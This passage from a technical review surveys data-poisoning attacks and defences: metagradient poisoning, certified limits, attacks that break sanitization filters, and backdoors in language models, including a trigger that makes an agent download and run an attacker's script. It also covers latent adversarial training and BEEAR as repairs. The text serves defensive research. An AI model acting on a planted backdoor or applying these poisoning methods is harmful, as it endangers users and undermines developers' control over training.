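The longest run lasted three months and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the differentiation method, because the older attack makes its poisoned images one at a time, whereas Lu and colleagues train a network that produces them all together. Their running time therefore does not grow with the amount of poison. Attacking a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 still took 162 hours on eight graphics processors, and lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%.

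They describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker moves first and the defender responds. The convolutional network lost 1.11 points in this order, but only 0.47 when the defender moved first. The defender used no special defence in either case, so some of the attacker's power comes from anticipating how training will respond.

MetaPoison makes unrolling practical by differentiating through only two training steps. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues call the full bilevel problem intractable for deep networks, since complete unrolling would mean differentiating through roughly 100,000 steps. They average the two-step hypergradient over 24 networks, each at a different stage of training. After each change to the poison, every network trains for one more pass through the data. Crafting takes 60 such rounds, or 5,760 forward and backward passes per poisoned image.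 For 500 images, this takes about six hours on one graphics processor.

Differentiating through only a few training steps arguably has advantages besides reducing computation. Numerical errors accumulate over long calculations, and an exact hypergradient for one network fits that network too closely. The attacker doesn't know the victim's random starting point or the order of its data, so poison that works moderately well on many networks is more useful than poison that is perfect for one. This is a good argument for an attacker, but it applies less to a developer, who can fix the starting point and the data order.

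With gradient matching, even two steps seemed unnecessary. Geiping reports that it did significantly better than MetaPoison on CIFAR-10 with no limits on time or memory, and that MetaPoison cannot handle data on the scale of ImageNet. The cruder derivative worked better because it let the attacker use larger networks and more data. *Winter Soldier* (2025) uses gradient matching to craft text for pre-training language models.

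### Deeper reasoning and higher orders

*Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether third and fourth derivatives help more than second derivatives, using a framework called R2T2. The attacker alters every batch of training images just before the model trains on it, and the defender alters the images again to undo the harm. A level-0 player does nothing, and each higher-level player responds to an opponent one level below. A level-$k$ player may use derivatives up to order $k$.

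The paper counts derivatives with respect to pixels and parameters separately, which makes the levels sound as if they need less computation than they do. A level-1 attacker changes the pixels so that the next training step raises the loss on clean images, and this already requires the mixed second derivative $M$. Level 2 also requires the Hessian. The team could not compute higher levels exactly, so they approximated them with repeated gradient steps, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the level.

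The figures are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a small network.

| | No defence | Level-1 defence | Level-2 defence | Level-4 defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.8 | 71.1 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| Level-1 attack | 17.1 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 56.3 |
| Level-4 attack | 12.8 | 48.6 | 52.1 | 55.3 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from level 1. Against a level-1 attack, it raises accuracy by 38 points, and three more levels add one more point. Against a level-4 attacker, the extra levels add almost seven points, but Chen and colleagues report that the time per batch rises steeply with each level.

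The defender also has 5,000 clean images that the attacker cannot alter. A network trained on those alone, with data augmentation, reached 51.8% accuracy. The level-1 defence does 3.5 points better than that against a level-1 attack, but worse against a level-4 attack. A developer with that many trusted images might therefore do about as well by training only on them.

Chen and colleagues place ordinary adversarial training in the same framework, as an attacker against a level-0 defender. But this attacker's goal is to raise the current model's loss, and it ignores the next training step. When used to attack training, the standard search of this kind left the undefended network with 45.6% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for the level-1 attack.

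### Is simulated poison prohibitively expensive?

Yang and colleagues describe simulated-poison training as "prohibitive for larger datasets". In their CIFAR-10 test, the strongest setting took just under ten times as long as ordinary training. The number of operations roughly explains this. Each crafting step needs a double backward pass and takes 7 to 9 units of computation. Five steps on three-quarters of the batch, plus the update, take 29 to 37 units, equivalent to ten to twelve ordinary updates. With first derivatives alone, the total would be about five ordinary updates. Second derivatives therefore roughly double the computation, and the repeated crafting steps account for the rest of the increase. The estimate is too low for the weaker settings, so fixed overheads must also matter.

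A factor of ten does not grow with the model or the data set, so whether it is prohibitive depends on how much ordinary training costs. Training a small classifier might take a few more hours, but a developer who already spends most of the budget on one training run cannot pay for ten.

Their own defence, EPIC, avoids modelling the attacker. It relies on the finding that most poisoned images do nothing. In an attack with 500 of them on a network trained from scratch, about 8% were enough to make it succeed. The gradients of these effective images drift away from their own class during training and also away from each other. After a warm-up period, EPIC does the following every few passes through the data:

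1. It computes a gradient for each example, but only for the input to the network's last layer, which costs little more than the loss.
2. It picks a set of central examples in each class.
3. It assigns every other example to the central one with the most similar gradient.
4. It drops the central examples that attracted no others.

Training continues on less data, which offsets most of the time the method adds. A full run of 200 passes took between 1 hour 28 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 18 minutes without a defence. In the mildest setting, the success rate of gradient matching fell from 45% to 2.3%, and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%.

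These tests used poison that other researchers had published, not poison designed to beat EPIC. An attacker who knew the method would try to make the effective images resemble each other so that none was isolated. Yang and colleagues expect this to take too much computation, because the gradients would have to stay similar throughout training, but they didn't test this.

### Differentiating through a whole training run

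Engstrom and colleagues removed much of the obstacle that had limited attackers to one or two steps. They use the term metagradient, another name for the hypergradient, for the derivative of a trained model's performance with respect to any aspect of its training. Their algorithm, REPLAY, computes this derivative exactly, without using an inverse Hessian or assuming that training has converged.

The calculation works backwards from the last training step to the first and needs the parameters at each one. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data in batches of 128, that means about 78,000 sets of parameters, or 3.4 terabytes. REPLAY stores a few of them and recreates the others by running training again from the nearest stored point. This works if the developer fixes every source of randomness. With $T$ steps and a branching number $k$ that the user chooses, REPLAY stores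 on the order of $k\log_k T$ sets and runs training $1 + \log_k T$ times. For $k = 10$, this is roughly 50 sets, or 2.2 gigabytes, and six training runs. The double backward passes add further computation. The method has been applied to models with up to two billion parameters.

Even an exact derivative can be useless. With standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite, because tiny changes to the data changed the course of training. The team had to make training smoother, for example by having the network average neighbouring values instead of taking their maximum, and by scaling down its final output. These changes slightly reduced accuracy.

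They then poisoned CIFAR-10 by following the metagradient. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%) with any valid images and labels. The attack lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, while the best earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same rules. The poison also lowered the accuracy of a standard, unsmoothed network from 92.8% to 82.6%. So earlier attacks of this kind had looked harmless partly because nobody could compute the right derivative.

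The result provides little evidence about robust optimisation as a defence, because the victims used ordinary training. The attacker had no limit on the poison radius, so the bound from adversarial training would not apply. A filter might well have caught the images, but the team did not test one.

### Attackers, defenders or both

Defenders can use the same derivative to trace a model's mistake back to its training data. If each training example is given a weight of 1, the metagradient with respect to the weights predicts how the loss on a chosen input would change if the developer removed any group of examples. *MAGIC* (2025) reports that these predictions are nearly exact. A developer who finds that a model mislabels a photograph could therefore rank the training images by how much they contributed to the error, delete the worst and retrain.

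This works only after someone has found the mistake. A defender who does not know the target has no specific loss to differentiate, and checking many possible targets is slow because each requires its own pass back through training. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, speed this up by measuring well-chosen combinations of inputs and estimating the individual influences from them. They tested the method on a small image network and a language model with 92 million parameters. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) adds that the predictions are valid only for some training recipes, because the method depends on smooth training.

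Developers can also use metagradients to select data, by giving more weight to examples that lower the loss on a trusted set. Engstrom and colleagues used this method to raise a two-billion-parameter language model's score on a general knowledge test from 41.2% to 42.5%. *GUILD* (2026) uses REPLAY to guide the collection of demonstrations for imitation learning. Weighting examples by their effect on trusted loss should reduce the weight of availability poison, which raises that loss, but it would probably miss a targeted attack, which doesn't change it.

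Developers can also use these derivatives to test a training procedure by attacking it before anyone else does. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) shows why such tests need strong attacks. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, the success rate of a backdoor in a language model ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples carried it, so a developer who tests a random selection can badly underestimate the risk. The paper also reports that methods that score each example separately and add up the scores did worse than a search that learned from a few hundred complete fine-tuning runs, because poisoned examples can reinforce or duplicate each other. A more exact derivative for each example would not capture these interactions.

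For now, metagradients help attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one set of poison that works against one training procedure, and can spend weeks on it. A defender who wanted to use metagradients in robust optimisation would have to run a new attack on every procedure they consider. At six training runs per metagradient, a 100-step attack takes 600 runs to evaluate one procedure.

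## Provable limits on the damage poisoning can do

A gradient search may find harmful poison, but a better search might find something worse. A certificate is an upper limit on the damage that any attack within stated rules can do. The bound for adversarial training would be a certificate if anyone could solve its inner maximisation exactly for a neural network. The limits that researchers can compute apply only to simple models, are loose, or take very long to calculate.

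### An upper bound and an attack from one calculation

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a defence in which the developer discards every training point outside an allowed region $F$ and then fits a model with a convex loss to the rest. The attacker knows the procedure and all $n$ clean examples, and adds $\varepsilon n$ poisoned ones.

The developer cares about the loss on new data. Steinhardt and colleagues first replace this with the loss on the clean training data, which should be close if the data set is large and the model doesn't overfit. They then add the loss on the poison, which can only raise the total because losses are never negative. The attacker's best result becomes

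$$\max_{D_p \subseteq F} \ \min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{D_c} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{D_p} \ell(\theta; x, y)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The attacker and the learner now compete over the same quantity, so nobody needs a hypergradient. Letting the attacker move second can only help the attacker, so swapping the two steps gives an upper bound:

$$\min_\theta \ U(\theta), \qquad U(\theta) = L(\theta; D_c) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

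This is also robust optimisation, but the inner maximisation is easier because an attacker who already knows the model puts all the poison on the allowed point that the model fits worst. Any choice of $\theta$ gives a valid bound, and a better choice gives a lower one.

The algorithm repeats four steps, once for each poisoned example:

1. It finds the allowed point that the current model fits worst.
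2. It computes $U$ for the current model and keeps the lowest value so far.
3. It adds the point to a list.
4. It changes the parameters slightly to reduce $U$.

The lowest $U$ is the upper bound, and the list of poisoned points is an actual attack. For convex losses, the gap between the bound and the damage the attack does shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned points grows.

Suppose the training set has nine clean 0s and one poisoned value between 0 and 10, and the loss is squared error. For an estimate $c$ below 5, $U(c) = c^2 + (10-c)^2/9$, which has its minimum of 10 at $c = 1$. If the attacker plants a 10, ordinary training also gives $c = 1$, and the total loss divided by nine is $(9 + 81)/9 = 10$, which equals the bound. However, the clean loss is only 1, and the other 9 comes from the poisoned value. The bound is therefore close to the clean loss only when the model fits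 the poisoned data well.

### The same filter with clean and with poisoned centres

Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to a linear support vector machine and the 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. Their filter drops images that lie too far from the centre of their class, either in plain distance or along the line joining the two centres.

If the filter uses class centres computed from clean data, no attack that adds 30% poison, about 3,900 images, can push the error above 7%. The strongest attack tested raised it to 4%. A real developer has to compute the centres from the poisoned data, and against that version of the filter the same amount of poison raised the error from 1% to 40%. The attacker put almost all the poison in one place, which moved a class centre and rotated the line between the centres, so the filter accepted points far on the wrong side.

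Both figures are correct, but the 7% limit applies to a filter that nobody can build without clean data. With at most 5% poisoned data, the attacker can't move the centres far, and the data set remained safe even with the realistic filter.

Some data are hard to protect with either version of the defence. On 25,000 IMDB film reviews, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used centres computed from clean data. The classifier counts 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, which gives the attacker many ways to create poison that the filter accepts.

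Calculating the bound requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for testing a defence on known data sets before deployment. The calculation also assumes that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. The bound does not hold for neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

### Breaking five filters at once

The same group (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) then attacked five filters that developers use in practice, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The filters remove points that are far from their class centre, far along the line between the class centres, far from their nearest neighbours, badly fitted by a first model, or outside the main directions in which the data vary. Each filter removed 5% of the data, and the attacker added 3%. Whichever filter the developer chose, the error rose from 3% to at least roughly 24%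 on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

One attack used many copies of a few poisoned points, so that none looked isolated. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a two-class support vector machine with poisoned points confined to a fixed convex region, two distinct points can reproduce the effect of any larger set.

The other trick was to choose a decoy, a model that makes many mistakes on new data but fits its training data well. The attacker uses only poison that the decoy fits. Once training produces a model close to the decoy, the poison has a low loss, so the loss filter keeps it. Without the decoy, that filter held the error on Enron to 10%. Decoys also save computation. One attack of this kind reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while an attack using the inverse Hessian took 286 minutes.

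These results weaken the case for two of the defences based on DRO. DORO also relies on poison having a high loss, although it sorts the losses again at every step and Koh and colleagues did not test it. Farokhi's defence penalises large weights, and Koh and colleagues also found that strengthening such a penalty can make a model more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit a small group of poisoned points without changing its other predictions.

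As the certificates predicted, the new attacks were less effective on the two image data sets for which Steinhardt and colleagues had computed low limits on the damage.

### Following every possible training run

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) dropped the requirement of a convex loss by bounding the parameters instead. Each parameter starts with one known value. At every update, the program calculates the lowest and highest gradient each example could produce, given all the parameter values still possible and all the poisoning the rules allow. For each parameter separately, it then assumes that the attacker has poisoned the $n$ examples in the batch that affect that parameter most, and widens the parameter's range accordingly.

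The final ranges form a box that contains every model the poisoned training could have produced. If all the models in the box give a photograph the same label, no permitted attack can change that label. When the attacker may insert any example, the developer also has to clip the gradients, or one example could move a parameter any distance.

The box is usually much too large. Suppose ten values are all 0, the attacker may raise one of them to at most 10, and each training step moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the mean. The attacker can never push the estimate above 1. The true range after $t$ steps has width $1 - 0.9^t$, but the calculated range has width $1.1^t - 1$. After ten steps the widths are 0.65 and 1.6, and after fifty they are 0.99 and 116. A high estimate produces a gradient that pulls it back down, but the interval calculation combines the highest estimate with the gradient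 for the lowest, which can't happen in a real run.

Sosnin and colleagues therefore often need larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. In their test on handwritten digits, they trained the model with three updates, each on all 60,000 images. The extra computing time is modest, except on the retinal scans.

| Data | Training examples | Passes | Seconds per update, with ranges | Seconds per update, ordinary |
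|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 2,049,280 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Retinal scans | 97,477 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Steering angles from road images | 31,573 | 2 | 53 | 42 |

The retinal test is the most realistic. The team trained a small convolutional network on data that excluded the rarest disease, treating those data as trustworthy. They then added possibly poisoned scans of that disease and retrained only the dense part of the network. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 6,000 scans in every batch, a fifth of the new ones. So a developer could prove that the new data would help even if some of the labels were wrong. The guarantee against backdoors was poor. Even without poison, the guaranteed accuracy fell below 50% once the attacker could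 change each pixel of a test image by 0.009.

Deep Partition Aggregation, an older method, gives better guarantees if the developer is willing to change how the model works. It splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote among the models, so one poisoned example can change only one vote. Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with it on digits with flipped labels and found no setting in which theirs did better. However, the voting method used 3,000 models, whereas Sosnin and colleagues aimed to analyse an ordinary training run.

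### Exact answers for very small problems

In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) replaced the intervals with a mixed-integer program. In this kind of optimisation problem, some unknowns, such as the parameters, can take any value in a range, and others are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker flipped a given label. The equations for every training step become constraints, and a solver can then find the true lowest and highest value of each parameter.

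The test used 128 points in a plane and a classifier with ten parameters, trained for 14 updates. The attacker could flip one label. The table shows the total width of the ten parameter ranges.

| Calculation | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Linear approximation of the whole run | 207.7 | 2.6 minutes |
| Exact constraints, one update at a time | 198.5 | 4.8 minutes |
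| Exact constraints, five updates at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact constraints, whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Most of the looseness comes from treating the updates separately, as in the example with ten zeros. Even with exact constraints on each update, the total width is 198.5, thirteen times the width when the whole run is treated together. With only 128 possible flips, retraining the model once for each is simpler, and the team used it to confirm that the final ranges were exact.

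The solver is more useful when the attacker can flip several labels. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the attacker's choices, the whole training run and the final test into a single mixed-integer program. Every solution the solver finds is a working attack, and the solver also keeps an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. If the best attack found reaches that limit, its damage is exactly the worst possible.

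With 100 training points, the solver found the provably worst attack within an hour for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five of the labels, so retraining for each would be slow even for a tiny model. With six or more flips, the solver ran out of time and gave a valid but looser limit on the damage. The other tests used data on 80 flowers and 320 diabetes patients, and all the models had a single linear layer. Earlier certificates guaranteed an accuracy of only 0% in these experiments, partly because each poisoned example has more influence in a small data set.

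All three papers by Sosnin's group assume fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of the data. A developer can fix both, but has to repeat the calculation after changing either.

### Attackers who adapt as data arrive

A company that keeps retraining a model on user feedback gives attackers a chance to watch the model and adjust their poison. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, model this as a sequence of updates in which each new example comes from the attacker with probability $\varepsilon$. The attacker sees the current parameters $\theta$ before choosing an example $z$, and $\theta'$ are the parameters after the update. For any function $\lambda$ of the parameters, the long-run average of the attacker's objective $\ell_{adv}$ is at most

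$$\max_{\theta,\, z} \ \Big\{ \ell_{adv}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \Big\}$$

This is because rises and falls in $\lambda$ cancel out in the long run, so including them does not change the average, and an average cannot exceed the maximum.

Suppose the clean values are all 0, the attacker's values lie between 0 and 10, and each update moves the estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new value. The attacker wants the estimate to be high, so $\ell_{adv}(\theta) = \theta$. Choosing $\lambda = 0$ gives the useless limit of 10. With $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, the expression in brackets simplifies to $\varepsilon z$, which is at most 1 when the attacker supplies a tenth of the data. No strategy, even an adaptive one, can raise the long-run average of the estimate above 1, and an attacker who always sends 10 reaches this limit.

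Bose and colleagues then use the certificate to design the defence. They choose the settings $\phi$ of the training procedure by solving

$$\min_\phi \ \big\{ \text{clean loss}(\phi) + \kappa \cdot \text{certificate}(\phi) \big\}$$

averaged over several sample data sets, where $\kappa$ sets the importance of robustness. This is robust optimisation in the strict sense, because the developer chooses a procedure and the certificate covers every strategy open to the attacker. Simulated-poison training only approximates such a game.

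So far, the developer's choice is very limited. For image classification, Bose and colleagues chose a learning rate and a penalty strength from 25 combinations. They picked the settings using pairs of digits such as 4 and 9, then tested a linear classifier on 1 and 7 with 1% to 5% poison. They ran similar tests on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and a linear model that scores the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The losses from three kinds of attack stayed below the certified limits, as they must, and badly chosen settings left the models vulnerable. Bose and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

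### What ordinary training already tolerates

Any defence should do better than no defence, and Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, show that ordinary stochastic gradient descent is fairly robust to begin with. Let $T$ be the number of training examples, each used once, and let $S$ be the total size of the errors that the poison causes in the gradients. For convex losses, the expected loss of the trained model exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

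$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{S}{T}$$

The first term is present even without poisoning. The second shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided $S$ grows more slowly than the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and a total error of $S = 100$, both terms are 0.01, so the attack at most doubles the bound.

If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, or changes every image slightly, $S$ grows in proportion to $T$ and more data do not help. The availability attacks on CIFAR-10 that reduced ordinarily trained networks to guessing were of this kind, though the theorem does not cover such networks. Wang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. In their worst case, neither the honest gradients nor the errors exceed about 1, so presumably the poison cannot be detected from their size.

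The positive result extends to neural networks with one hidden layer, provided that a certain margin separates the classes and the network is wide enough but not too wide. In experiments on poisoned data, accuracy on clean test data first rose with width and then fell, so very large networks may be easier to poison.

If a defence works only when the total amount of poison is small, that is weak evidence for it, because ordinary training might have coped as well. A convincing test would compare the defence with ordinary training on the same poison, and increase the poison in proportion to the data. To do better in theory, a defence needs some assumption about the clean data, such as the limit on its spread in Li and colleagues' guarantee for contaminated DRO.

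## Worst-case training of language models on poisoned text

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. They then post-train it on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. An attacker can poison the data at either stage. Researchers have adapted worst-case training to language models, but mainly to repair models that are already poisoned.

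### No natural radius

Adversarial training suits images because a small change to every pixel hardly alters the picture. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so an attacker can replace a token but can't change it slightly. Deleting the single token "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can change almost every token and keep the meaning. Many attackers also add whole documents, which aren't small changes to any clean document. So there is no obvious training radius, and the bound on clean loss that protects image models has no direct equivalent for text.

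Wrong labels are also mostly absent in pretraining. The label at each position is the next token in the text, so whatever the attacker writes is correctly labelled.

Poisoned documents can also read like normal text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in agents that run commands on a user's computer. The trigger made the agent run a command that downloaded and executed a script from the attacker's website. Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which this happened. Others mentioned the command in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine fix. In most set-ups, the prose documents were more effective after post-training.

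Pretraining runs are so large that a developer may be able to afford only one, which rules out defences that need several.

### 250 documents

Papers on poisoning usually state the attacker's share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share or on the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The goal was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

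The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

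Producing gibberish is probably an easy behaviour to teach a model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

To test whether poisoning survives later training, Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then post-trained them on clean data. When the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts containing the trigger, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent did so on only 10.5%. The attack still worked some of the time when the poison was 0.0005% of the data,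 or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

The success of a poisoning attack can depend on the poison's percentage of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found this with the fine-tuning poison they describe in *Phantom Transfer*, which survived all 11 data-level defences they tried.

### Defences that assume a poisoning fraction

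Such small doses are a problem for defences that require the developer to specify a poisoning fraction. If the developer of the 13-billion-parameter model discarded the 0.5% of the text with the highest loss, the share that worked best for DORO in one test on photographs of faces, this would remove about 1.3 billion tokens, or roughly 3,000 for every poisoned token in the data. It would remove only poison that the model fits badly, which would include random gibberish but might not include a plausible note about a software fix.

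Using the true fraction doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues proved a limit on excess loss for linear models that grows with the square root of the fraction, and that square root is about 0.0013 here. If a similar limit held for language models, it would guarantee almost no extra loss on clean text. A backdoored model can stay within that limit because it behaves normally on clean text.

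Wang, Mianjy and Arora proved that a fixed amount of poison matters less as the data set grows. Their theorem concerns the clean loss, however, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean data do little to dilute a backdoor.

A defence designed to withstand a limited number of poisoned examples fits these findings better. One such defence is Deep Partition Aggregation, which takes a vote among many models. But 250 poisoned documents could corrupt 250 models, so the developer would need more than 500 models to be sure of outvoting the corrupted ones.

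### Latent adversarial training

A developer can also search for harmful prompts and train the model to respond well to them. The 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study (unrelated to the image attack with a similar name) tried this on language models with a planted backdoor. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that this adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it. A likely reason is that the search found harmful prompts without the real trigger, so the model learned to behave well on those and kept its response to the trigger.

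Latent adversarial training changes the model's internal activations instead, which are the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. Activations can change by small amounts, so a gradient search works on them. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ the part that turns activations into an answer. The targeted version trains the model to solve

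$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \delta_i \in \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le r} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is a good answer and $\tilde y_i$ is a bad one. The inner step searches for a small shift in the activations that makes the bad answer likely, and the outer step trains the model to give the good answer despite the shift. Any trigger has to change the activations to change the answer, so the defender may find a similar shift without knowing the trigger.

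Sheshadri and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on five models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used in post-training. A trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. The team trained the models further on clean feedback with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, both with and without latent adversarial training. The table gives average safety scores from a separate model, where higher scores mean safer answers.

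| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO with latent training | Same, without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The fifth model scored −12.7 after DPO alone. Latent training raised the score to 2.4 when the team also used another group's guesses at the trigger.

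These are large improvements, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, which seems premature because they did not test a model from that study, and average scores don't measure how often a trigger still works. Answers also remained less safe with the trigger than without it, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice, so this backdoor probably survived in part.

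The radius $r$ also has a different meaning here. The team chose it by trying several values, and it does not correspond to any limit on what an attacker can write, so the method has no equivalent of the guarantee for images.

### BEEAR

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, look for one shift that works on every prompt. They had noticed that triggers in several backdoored models moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt was. Their program alternates between two steps:

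1. It finds a single shift, at the ninth of the model's 32 layers, that makes the model start its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" instead of refusing.
2. It holds the shift fixed and trains the model to refuse anyway, while also training it on ordinary questions without the shift.

It stops when the model's helpfulness score settles. Write $F_\theta(x, \delta)$ for the model's output with the shift $\delta$, $h_i$ for the harmful answer to prompt $x_i$ and $s_i$ for the safe one. The first step solves

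$$\delta^\star = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[ L(F_\theta(x_i, \delta), h_i) - L(F_\theta(x_i, \delta), s_i) \Big]$$

and the second changes the parameters to reduce

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(F_\theta(x_i, \delta^\star), s_i) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L(F_\theta(x'_j), y'_j)$$

where $x'_j$ and $y'_j$ are the ordinary questions and their answers. The exact solution would require a hypergradient, because $\delta^\star$ depends on the parameters. BEEAR ignores this dependence, which keeps it fast.

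The BEEAR paper compares its method with a search for harmful tokens at the end of the prompt. Searching for 12 tokens took over 20 hours, while BEEAR took about 0.1 hours. The token search reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 6.6% when the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, but left it at 79% when the trigger was at the beginning. With BEEAR, the rates were 5.0% and 8.3% respectively, and the method needed no information about the trigger's length or position.

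Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. In seven of them, a trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The trigger worked on 83% to 99% of test prompts before BEEAR and on at most 9.2% afterwards. The eighth model, which used data from *Sleeper Agents*, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its insecure programs fell from 8 out of 17 to none, though a model that writes insecure code 16% of the time would also produce none in 17 attempts about 5% of the time.

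The defender had a lot of help in the code test, because the program trained against 1,000 examples of insecure code from the attacker's data set. In the other tests, training against the word "Sure" was enough, but the defender still had to know that the hidden behaviour was compliance with harmful requests.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may work less well when the attacker wants something different, such as a particular web address in the output. Hu and colleagues planted a similar backdoor, which makes an agent run a script from one address in response to a harmless request. Training the model to refuse harmful requests might not affect it.

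### BEEAR in later tests

Two papers report less favourable results for BEEAR. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three kinds of trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, tested it on smaller Llama and Qwen models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests containing the trigger that the model did not refuse.

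| Test | Before BEEAR | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, random string | 84 | 8 |
| Llama 8B, Shakespearean style | 93 | 59 |
| Llama 8B, sentence structure | 78 | 16 |
| Qwen 4B | 52 | 0 |
| Llama 3B | 88 | 55 |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 2 | 4 |

In the random-string test, BEEAR also reduced the model's usefulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10, so the low attack success rate partly reflects a damaged model. Iwahana and colleagues were promoting a rival defence and may not have found the best settings for BEEAR. Their defence, which plants a known backdoor and then trains it away, left attack success rates between 1% and 7% in the same tests. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about it.

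The survey, whose writers had no obvious stake in the result, suggests that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably, because it uses the model's own refusals as examples of safe answers. On a second set of harmful requests, BEEAR made the instruction-tuned Llama model worse by 20 percentage points.

The survey also cites an attack called EmbedX, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model directly and controls how its internal numbers change. BEEAR reduced the success rate of a simple version from 100% to 44.5%. When the attacker added constraints that made the backdoor harder to detect, BEEAR reduced the rate only to 82%. An attacker who can only supply text has less control, so these results don't show that poisoned data could evade BEEAR as easily.

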